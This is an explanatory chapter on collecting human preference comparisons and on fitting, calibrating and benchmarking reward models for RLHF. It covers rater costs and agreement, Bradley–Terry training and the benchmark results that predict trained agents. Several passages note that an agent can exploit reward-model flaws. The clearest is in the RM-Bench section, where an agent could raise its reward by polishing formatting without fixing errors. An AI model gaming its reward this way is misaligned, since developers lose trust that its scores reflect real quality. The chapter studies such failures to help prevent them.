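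Comparing more than two outputs at once saves reading time. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four summaries together so that they only had to read the article once. Picking the best of four gives three comparisons, and ranking all four gives six. But all six come from one person's reading of one text, so a single misunderstanding can spoil several of them. The 2020 project used pairs, and so does HelpSteer3.

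### Asking for more than a choice

Raters can also say how much better the chosen output is. HelpSteer3 lets them rate either answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or mark both as so bad that neither is valid, but they cannot choose a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used the same scale in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They say they left out ties to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look for small differences.

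Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer adds almost no work, and it helps train a better reward model. On RewardBench, a test made of pairs with a known better answer, a reward model that gave strong preferences more weight in training scored 92.7, compared with 91.5 for one that ignored strength. Strong preferences are also more stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first said "much better" and 59% when they had said "slightly better".

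Some projects therefore discard weak preferences, as Bai and colleagues did with the weakest grade. Stiennon and colleagues tested this and found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. Giving them less weight seems a better default than deleting them.

Written reasons are much more expensive to collect. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took just under a minute to make a judgement and about five times as long to explain it afterwards. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) budgeted about €2.50 for each explained comparison of computer code, based on six comparisons an hour at about €15 an hour.

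Raters' reasons for their choices have a mixed record as training material. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write the human reason before naming the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, against 90.0 for a model trained only to name the better answer. Generative reward models have since made more use of reasons. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, reuses those in HelpSteer3 to test whether its reward model judges answers by the right differences. Reasons also let a developer check whether a rater read the answers, and asking for them on a sample of items may be enough for that.

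### Crowdworkers or experts

Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers few instructions and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. They guessed that people who wrote well would judge well, so they spot-checked the writing of the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data. They did not filter workers by label quality. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor.

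Cheap raters can also end up costing more than expensive ones if much of their work is unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to discard the work of 23 out of 41 crowdworkers, whose task was to decide whether "they" refers to one person or several. The crowdworkers' nominal price was $41 per 100 examples, but counting only usable answers raised it to $93, compared with $69 for local students.

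Screened raters do not always agree with each other more often than unscreened ones. OpenAI's InstructGPT team chose its raters by testing how well they recognised harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Agreement measures consistency, and a screening test may select for other qualities.

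Difficult subjects need raters who know them. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries worked on HelpSteer3. Those who judged scientific answers needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed experience as software engineers, and those who judged answers in other languages had to be fluent in them.

### What comparisons cost in 2026

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that an ordinary human comparison costs about $1.30, based on crowdwork from 2022. The labelling vendor Digital Divide Data quotes a range from well under a dollar to several dollars.

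Expert pay is far higher and varies widely. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI laboratories, pays an average of $111 an hour and advertises $110 to $250 for doctors. Simple labelling tasks elsewhere pay $12 to $25. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* found recruiters offering attorneys $400. Rates for the same field also differ between platforms. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed typical hourly rates for law, medicine and finance as $300 at the best-paying platform and $24 at the worst.

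If a doctor completes six comparisons an hour, with an explanation for each, Mercor's advertised rates work out to $18 to $42 per comparison. Having three doctors judge the same comparison would cost $55 to $125. Wages are only part of the total cost, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and developers discard more of the early batches because the instructions are still changing.

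A language model can produce comparisons for one or two cents each, including the cost of writing the answers. Banerjee and colleagues spent equal budgets on human and synthetic comparisons to train three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human comparisons on helpfulness or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Synthetic data did at least as well at every budget where they tried both. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but never on summarisation. Splitting the money between human and synthetic data did not help.

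These results make it hard to justify buying a small set of general-purpose human comparisons. They are weaker evidence about expert judgement, because the tasks were ordinary chat and Reddit summaries. A language model also judged the answers, so habits it shared with the model that labelled the synthetic data could have counted as quality.

### How many people should judge each item

The 2020 summarisation project usually collected one label per comparison, and drew 10 to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement. HelpSteer3 had three to five people label every item. The better choice depends on how far extra votes reduce the error.

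Suppose each rater picks the worse output 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three raters is wrong if all three are wrong (0.2³ = 0.008) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096). Using the majority vote instead of a single rater therefore lowers the error rate from 20% to 10.4%.

Now suppose that on half the items something misleads or persuades all three in the same way, such as a confident tone, so that they in effect cast a single vote. On those items the error rate stays at 20%. Overall it is

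0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10.4% = 15.2%.

Half of the benefit of using three raters instead of one is lost. Adding more raters can't recover it, because even a thousand would leave an error rate of 10% from the items on which they all vote alike. If raters vote alike on every item, three are no better than one.

In the summarisation project, individual raters agreed with researchers 72% of the time on one part of the data, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right and the raters' mistakes were independent, the majority would agree with them 81% of the time. Shared mistakes among the raters could explain the shortfall, but so could mistakes by the researchers. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they were equally good, independent judges, each would be right about 84% of the time, and the majority of three independent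 raters would agree with them only about 78% of the time, close to the 77% observed.

Three votes on one comparison also cost as much as one vote on each of three comparisons. For training the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues preferred more comparisons to more votes on each. Extra votes are easier to justify for a test set, where each label is treated as the correct answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) takes this approach with MultiPref, a dataset with four votes per item. It trains on one randomly chosen vote per item, to imitate typical practice, and tests against the majority vote.

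Agreement rates in published projects vary with both the task and the raters. The rate in *TaP* (2025), which had people label 300 pairs, is near the top of the range.

| Project | Task | Two raters | Rater and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four, Reddit summaries | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four, happiest continuation | 38% | 44% | 62% |
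| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | 72% | 72–77% | 73% |
| Bai and colleagues | Better of two chat replies | not given | 63% | not given |
| *TaP* | Better of two answers | nearly 80% | not given | not given |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Better of two chat replies | not given | not given | 80% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Better of two summaries | not given | not given | 60% |

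Guessing gives 25% in the first two rows and about 50% in the rest. The last two rows rest on 50 items each.

Filtering can make agreement look much better than it was. The HelpSteer datasets report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, weighted to penalise large disagreements most. On HelpSteer2 the raw figure was 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar votes on each item and dropping items where even those were far apart raised it to 0.843. Removing the 22% of items whose average was near zero raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3's 0.89 also comes after filtering. Removing votes that disagree is bound to raise agreement, so a buyer should ask for the raw figure too.

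### Honest errors, and what corrects them

Raters can give bad labels by mistake, and the causes of these mistakes leave signs that a developer can look for. Deliberately false labels need different defences.

**Fatigue and haste.** Tired raters fail attention checks, answer faster than anyone could read, or contradict their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs and other irregularities. Scale AI mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had already agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. But those questions used outputs from the original model, so raters could spot them more easily as training changed the model.

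Working conditions contribute to the problem. A contractor interviewed for Bianet's *Humans in the machine* described a client cutting the time allowed per task and withholding pay for work that ran over. Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. They also included comparisons between model and human summaries in most batches to check whether raters' preference between the two drifted, and found that it stayed roughly constant.

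**Length and confidence.** Raters consistently favour longer or more confident outputs, so agreement rates don't reveal this bias. It shows up when winning outputs are longer or more assured than losing ones more often than their quality explains. In the 2020 project, differences in length accounted for about a third of the largest model's advantage over supervised fine-tuning. Comparing outputs of similar length, or adjusting for length afterwards, shows how much of the preference remains.

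Confidence is harder to measure because someone has to check the facts. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but the crowdworkers still often preferred answers with broken web links. HelpSteer3's instructions encourage raters to search the internet. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters see reference notes and score each answer separately for factual grounding, safety and format before they compare the two.

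**Unclear instructions.** Raters who share an understanding of the task that differs from the researchers' may agree with each other but not with the researchers, as in the copying case. If the raters also interpret the instructions differently from one another, agreement is low both among them and with the researchers. Splitting the question into separate criteria can help. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that raters agreed 61.7% of the time on which answer was better overall, but 69.0% on which was more helpful and 66.5% on safety. Differences between vendors can also be a sign of unclear instructions. In HelpSteer3, raters from one company mostly gave firm preferences and those from another mostly hedged, though the second group may also have had easier prompts.

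**Real disagreement.** Raters can disagree without either being wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In a sample they examined by hand, the amount of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while factual and other errors played a part in 14% and 24%. Vague prompts were another common cause. For example, when asked to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself and another displayed a command prompt.

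The clearest sign of real disagreement is strong preferences in both directions on the same pair, which Zhang and colleagues found on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Discussion helps to separate these cases from oversights. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, although some of that agreement may have come from people giving way to each other. A more specific prompt resolves some of the remaining splits. For the others, a majority vote wrongly records a difference in taste as a fact, and reward models trained on majority labels predicted clear winners where people were divided. Developers should store every vote, so that the reward model can at least learn that opinion was split.

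**Raters who use AI.** A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better submits the chatbot's preference as if it were a person's. AI suggestions also influence labels when raters are given them openly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 raters on subjective labelling tasks. Raters who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and adopted so many of the suggestions that the overall distribution of labels changed.

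Raters' undisclosed use of language models is hard to spot because it can make the data look better. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. If many raters consult similar models, agreement will rise, and a developer who measures quality by agreement will see an improvement. A sudden rise is worth investigating, especially if the labels also start to match a popular model's verdicts. HelpSteer3's rules forbid raters from using language-model tools. To enforce such a ban, a developer can have a small group judge some of the same items under supervision and compare the results.

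## Fitting the reward model and testing it before use

A stored comparison records only that someone chose answer A over answer B. To train an agent, developers need a score for each answer, including answers that nobody has compared. They assume a rule that links scores to choices, then look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

### From choices to scores

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies DPO. Give each answer a positive strength s, and suppose that people choose A over B with probability

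P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A is three times as strong as B, people choose it three times out of four. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so developers set s = exp(r) and let the network produce the score r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) then gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

the logistic function of the score difference.

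The rule implies that odds multiply. If people choose A over B at odds of 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, it predicts that they will choose A over C at 6 to 1. Real choices need not follow this pattern. If a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

Fitting the model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns this into a loss to minimise, which for one comparison is

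loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people choose the first answer is σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the rater chose the first answer, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, but if the label was recorded backwards, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17.

Each comparison changes the score difference in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected. Here that probability is 0.31 if the label is correct and 0.69 if it is reversed. A correct label widens the gap and a reversed one narrows it, so one wrong label on this pair cancels slightly more than two correct ones.

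Random mistakes do limited damage if there is enough data. If raters pick the worse of two similar answers 20% of the time, the loss is lowest when the better answer scores 1.39 higher, because σ(1.39) ≈ 0.8. Perfect labels would produce a larger gap, but the ranking is still correct. Biases that raters share, such as a preference for longer answers, are more harmful because they can make the worse answer score higher.

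When labels never conflict, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so nothing stops the model from becoming extremely confident. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem on the 10% of its data with the strongest preferences. The training loss fell quickly to zero while the loss on held-out comparisons rose, apparently because the model had learned surface patterns. Label smoothing, which treats each label as correct with a probability slightly below 1, reduced the problem. With a probability of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the gap is log 9, or about 2.2, instead of infinite.

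### What the loss leaves undetermined

Liu and colleagues point out that the loss depends only on differences between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same probability as 1.2 and 0.4, and the constant added to the scores can differ for each prompt. If a poem scores 1.2 and an answer about tax scores 0.4, that is no evidence that the poem is better. A rule such as "discard everything below zero" also has no clear meaning.

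Reinforcement learning mostly avoids this problem, because common algorithms compare each rollout's score with the scores of other rollouts for the same prompt, so the added constant cancels. The problem returns when developers filter a dataset by comparing scores across prompts, or add a fixed bonus to the scores.

The difference between two scores does have a meaning. A gap of 0.8 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring output 69% of the time, and a gap of 1.6 predicts 83%. Developers often normalise the scores anyway by subtracting the average over a reference set of outputs and dividing by the standard deviation. This makes two reward models easier to compare, but it also changes how the reward trades off against the KL penalty. Doubling every score has the same effect on which agent is best as halving the strength of the penalty, so developers should save the average and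 standard deviation with the model.

A single score also loses information when people disagree. Suppose 60 people out of 100 slightly prefer A and the other 40 find A offensive. The fitted gap is log(60/40), or 0.41 in A's favour, because the loss counts people's choices but doesn't measure how strongly they feel. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, when the data leave out such differences between people, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers roughly by how often they win. This ranking can differ from one based on average benefit.

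### Building a model that outputs a score

A discriminative reward model starts as an ordinary language model. Developers remove the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and replace it with a layer that produces one number. The model processes the prompt and answer together. The new layer takes its input from the last token, because only at that position has the model processed the whole text. If the code uses a padding token by mistake, it still returns a number, so the error can go unnoticed.

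A reward model's starting weights often come from the supervised fine-tuned model that will also become the agent. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from many starting points and found that the choice matters a great deal. In mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct beat some built on models ten times larger. Two starting models derived from Llama 3.1 8B with different later training also produced reward models with different strengths.

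In the same experiments, eight of the 18 best reward models were trained with two passes over the comparisons, although developers usually follow the common advice to make only one to avoid overfitting. Mixing two public datasets gave a better average score than either alone for every starting model, because one helped most with safety and staying on topic and the other with factual accuracy.

The amount of training data varies widely. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes one model trained on 80,000 pairs and another trained on more than 2.4 million. The first model led the original RewardBench leaderboard when the model was released, so a small, well-chosen set can be enough to do well on a benchmark.

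Developers can train an ensemble of several reward models and average their scores, as Christiano and colleagues did with three networks in 2017. A wide spread between the scores indicates that the reward is uncertain. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's chat comparisons, changing only the order of the data. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the ten models' average score was higher for the answer the rater had rejected. In one of these pairs, the rater was recorded as preferring "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying for a test.

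GPT-4 then judged held-out pairs as a check on whether such labels were wrong. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the ensemble supported that label most strongly, on 54.4% where the ensemble gave the two responses nearly equal scores, and on 16.4% where the ensemble opposed the label most strongly. Reversing the most suspect training labels improved accuracy. However, GPT-4 and the ensemble may both favour the majority view on questions of taste, and reversing a minority's labels removes its opinion from the data. It is safer to use the ensemble to choose which pairs to send back to people.

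Other designs make a single model predict a range of scores. Wang, He and colleagues attach a small diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples, to a frozen language model. Sampling repeatedly gives a distribution of rewards for one answer. Among answers that several people had rated, those with more disagreement were more likely to have a distribution with several peaks. Developers can use the average as an ordinary reward or a low value from the distribution as a cautious one.

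### Models that write before they score

Training a generative reward model usually means having it write several critiques of the same pair and rewarding those that end in the verdict people gave. Because a critique can reach that verdict by luck, Wang, Wang and colleagues also reward sound reasoning. A critique gets −1 if its format is invalid, 0 if its verdict is wrong and 1 if its verdict is right, plus a bonus if its main points match those of a human critique. Wrong verdicts get no bonus, because the reasoning behind them was almost always wrong too.

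A generative model can also gather evidence as it judges, which a scoring layer cannot do. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a written procedure and a library of rubrics, checklists, calculation tools and other aids. The model selects the aids each case needs and records evidence for each criterion before giving a verdict. With the same underlying model, this raised the average score on three benchmarks from 83.9 to 86.2. Pasting the library into the prompt instead lowered the average to 81.0, so the extra material helped only when the model used it selectively.

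Liu and colleagues report that generative reward models usually outperform discriminative ones built on the same language model at some reasoning tasks, especially picking the best of several answers. Discriminative models also generalize less well to unfamiliar subjects and formats. But generative models are slower, and comparing answers in pairs adds many more calls. A discriminative model can score eight rollouts in eight calls, while a generative model that compares every pair needs 28.

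For reasoning tasks, a reward model can score the complete answer or, if it is a process reward model, every step. According to Liu and colleagues, step scores often help to select or search for solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear because noisy step scores give the agent more errors to exploit.

| Design | Preferable when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One discriminative model | Training needs millions of scores, and the comparisons resemble the agent's task | Gives no reason for a score, and may fail on unfamiliar outputs |
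| Ensemble | Developers need to know which scores to distrust | Cost rises with each member, and members trained on the same data share its errors |
| Generative model | Judging takes reasoning or reference material, or people need to audit the verdicts | Slow, and the stated reason may be wrong |
| Process reward model | The task has clear steps and reliable labels for each | Step labels are expensive and often noisy |

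A discriminative model can also score everything first and pass only close cases to a generative one, which keeps most of the discriminative model's speed.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The first test is to set aside some comparisons before training and count how often the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%. All the answers to a given prompt should go in the same set, either training or test, or the test will include text the model was trained on.

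A perfect reward model would score below 100%, because some test labels are wrong. If each researcher on the 2020 summarisation project was right about 84% of the time, as their agreement rate suggests, a reward model that always picked the better summary would score about 84% against one researcher's labels. A reward model that scored 90% would have to be predicting some of the researcher's mistakes.

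Small differences in accuracy also mean little. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about three points either way. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested generative judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to leading commercial systems, and all scored between 72% and 80% on HelpSteer3. On PPE-Preference, a set of human votes released with *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.7% and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 69.8%. The newer model may be worse at predicting popular taste but no worse at judging quality.

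### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. To check this, developers group held-out pairs by predicted probability and count how often people chose the answer the model favoured. If the model predicted 90% for a group but people chose the favoured answer in only 75% of the pairs, the model is overconfident.

A simple correction is to divide every score by the same constant. A prediction of 90% corresponds to a score gap of log 9, or 2.2, and 75% to log 3, or 1.1, so in this example the constant is 2. This leaves every ranking unchanged, so an accuracy test cannot detect overconfidence. If different groups of pairs need different constants, rescaling is not enough, and the model needs better data or smoother labels.

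Calibration matters because reinforcement learning responds to the size of a reward as well as its rank. RewardBench 2 includes a set of 102 questions, called Ties, that tests something close to calibration. One question asks for a colour of the rainbow and has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than any gap among the correct answers. A reward model that strongly favours "red" over "green" would train the agent to give the same answer every time.

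### Outputs from a newer agent

Held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data, but the reward model is used to score the outputs of the agent being trained. The direct test is to sample new outputs from the current agent, have people compare them, and measure the reward model's accuracy on those comparisons.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show how far a reward model's accuracy on public data can differ from its accuracy on the agent's outputs. They trained five reward models on different mixes of comparisons between the agent's outputs and comparisons from UltraFeedback, the public set of chat comparisons. A larger existing reward model supplied all the labels and served as the true reward. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was 76.2% accurate on UltraFeedback answers but only 58.7% accurate on the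 agent's outputs. The one trained only on the agent's outputs was 63.0% accurate on UltraFeedback answers and 66.0% accurate on the agent's outputs. Choosing between these two by held-out accuracy on UltraFeedback would have favoured the one that was less accurate on the agent's outputs.

The preferences can shift as well as the outputs. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, each with its own prompts, answers and labelling rules. They trained a small language model on the original labels of one dataset, then used it to label more of that dataset's pairs to train a larger model with about 8 billion parameters. They tested whether the larger model would outperform the small one, first on the same dataset and then on the others.

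Success on the first dataset often did not carry over to others. In one harmlessness test, the larger model beat its teacher by 1.48 points on familiar data but by only 0.52 on another dataset. In an opposite case, a larger model trained on HelpSteer3 with one method of improving the labels beat its teacher by 9.95 and 6.25 points on the other two helpfulness sets but scored 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3 itself.

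Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset overwrites the language model's existing general features, so they added a penalty for moving its internal states too far from where they started. When the larger model was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its lead over its teacher rose from 0.60 to 4.41 points with the penalty. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even with the penalty, one Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic's data.

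These experiments used labels from a small model, so the numbers may not apply to reward models trained directly on human choices. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect real differences in what the raters of each dataset wanted. Either way, a developer who uses a public dataset needs a test set labelled under the developer's own instructions.

### Length, format and order

A reward model can score the better answer higher for a bad reason, such as its neater layout. To check for this, developers change something that should not matter and score the answer again. They can add headings, repeat a point in different words, replace a list with a paragraph or swap the order of two answers. A change in score is large if it approaches the usual gap between a good answer and a bad one.

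Public tests apply the same idea. *RightDiff* uses RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model notices a subtle error and whether it overrates polish. In the easy pairs the better answer also has the more polished style, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the worse answer is the more polished one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores for public reward models, including these:

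| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 71.0 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.6 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |

Two of these models do worse than guessing on the hard pairs, so style outweighs correctness in their scores more than half the time. The average can hide this, as the LDL model's average is higher than Nemotron's but its score on the hard pairs is about ten points lower. An agent trained with the LDL model could probably raise its reward by improving its formatting without fixing its errors.

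Reducing the bias can make a reward model worse on easy pairs. *Patterning in Practice* modified the training data for a 9-billion-parameter reward model and raised its score on hard pairs from 42.4 to 52.6, but its score on easy pairs fell from 87.6 to 82.0. One would expect this drop if the model had been using style as a shortcut. The average score rose by less than two points.

The order of the answers matters mainly for models that read both together. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a generative judge changed its verdict on 21.9% of items when the answers swapped places, compared with 0.19% for a reward model that scored each answer separately. Developers can run the generative judge in both orders and discard verdicts that change, which doubles the computation.

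### Benchmarks and their current scores

*RewardBench* (2024) collected about 3,000 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with one better and one worse answer. Leading reward models soon scored above 90%. Malik and colleagues built its successor, RewardBench 2, from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user requests that had not appeared in other tests. It covers factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic, as well as the Ties questions.

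In every subset except Ties, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the correct answer the highest score. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A model that picks the better of two answers 80% of the time would beat all three wrong answers only 51% of the time if its errors were independent. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first version of the benchmark.

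The best result that Malik and colleagues list is 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 98.4 on staying on topic and 96.7 on safety but only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reported 85.0 for Skill-RM. These are some of the scores in their comparison, which also includes RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a test of correctness:

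| Grader | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM, with extra material for each prompt | Generative with tools | 86.0 | 91.5 | 89.7 |
| Skill-RM | Generative with tools | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Discriminative | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | Generative with rubrics | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Prompted language model | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
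| GPT-4o | Prompted language model | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |

The system in the first row used evidence that the others did not have, such as reference answers, so the fairest comparison is between 85.0 and 84.1. A small discriminative model from 2025 still scores within a point of a much slower system more than three times its size. Some publications report RewardBench 2 scores above 90, including 93.4 for GPT-5 in Lai and colleagues' tests. Those scores do not belong in the same ranking because they come from a version with only two answers per prompt.

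General benchmarks can also fail to measure the ability a developer needs. IF-RewardBench measures how well a grader ranks answers by how closely they follow instructions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement with the reference ranking and 0 meaning none. Chen and colleagues list the same Skywork model at 0.13 and Skill-RM at 0.52, although the two score almost the same on RewardBench 2. Specialist fields have their own tests, such as *LegalRewardBench* (2026) for law. General language models rank highest as judges on that test, led by Claude Opus 4.7 with 86.9%, and providing a reference answer significantly improves the judging.

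### How well the tests predict the trained agent

Benchmark scores predict well how good a reward model is at picking the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had an agent write 16 answers to each question in a range of tasks and let each of 113 reward models pick the best. The average quality of a model's picks correlated with its RewardBench 2 score at 0.87.

The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same agent with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced worse agents, but those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 68 produced agents of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different line of models than the agent or had learned from a different kind of prompt. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had already found that,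 among the top models of 2024, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

Razin, Wang and colleagues explain part of the difference. Picking the best answer depends only on which answer ranks first, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that task. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose an agent gives one of two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p. The push towards the better answer is p(1 − p) times the score gap. At p = 0.5, a reward model with a gap of 0.8 gives a push of 0.2, while one with a gap of 0.02 gives 0.005. Both models rank the answers correctly, but the agent learns forty times more slowly from the second.

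Reward variance measures how widely the scores of an agent's likely outputs spread around their average. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than one would raise the variance, but normalisation undoes that. The problem arises when a reward model separates outputs the agent almost never produces but gives nearly equal scores to the ones it usually produces.

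The experiment used the five reward models, the true reward, and an altered version of the true reward that kept every ranking but squeezed the scores together. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter agent on each reward.

| Source of the reward | Variance | Accuracy on the agent's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the agent's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
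| Trained half on the agent's outputs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. On UltraFeedback, the agent's improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because the comparison included the squeezed reward, which the researchers built to show that a more accurate reward can lead to slower improvement. The average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

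High variance does not help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between agents, so no single ranking can be right for all of them.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which of a reward model's mistakes matter. In a simplified model of training, an answer's probability grows at a rate equal to its current probability times how far its score is above average. Suppose an agent gives a mediocre answer 60% of the time, with a score 0.1 above average, and an excellent answer 1% of the time, with a score 0.8 above average. The mediocre answer's probability grows at a rate of 0.06 and the excellent one's at 0.008, so training can get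 stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time.

If a reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score, the error would help the agent avoid getting stuck on it. Other errors have almost no effect, such as those on outputs that the agent rarely produces or that already score below average. Ordinary accuracy counts all errors equally. Shang and colleagues devised versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the trained agent's performance better, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

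Checking a generative reward model's critiques can reveal flaws that its accuracy doesn't show. Lai and colleagues trained the same agent twice, once with Qwen3-14B as the grader and once with RRM-32B. The two graders' accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The agent trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. When RRM-32B gave the right verdict on HelpSteer3, its reasoning was wrong 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B might, for instance, prefer a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a failed presentation because the reply used bullet points, and an agent trained on that preference learns to write bullet points.

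This result comes from comparing only two graders, which differ in size and training as well as in their reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and decided whether other models' critiques matched them, which helps to explain why its own reasoning failed in under 6% of its correct verdicts on every benchmark. Human critiques would be a more independent standard.

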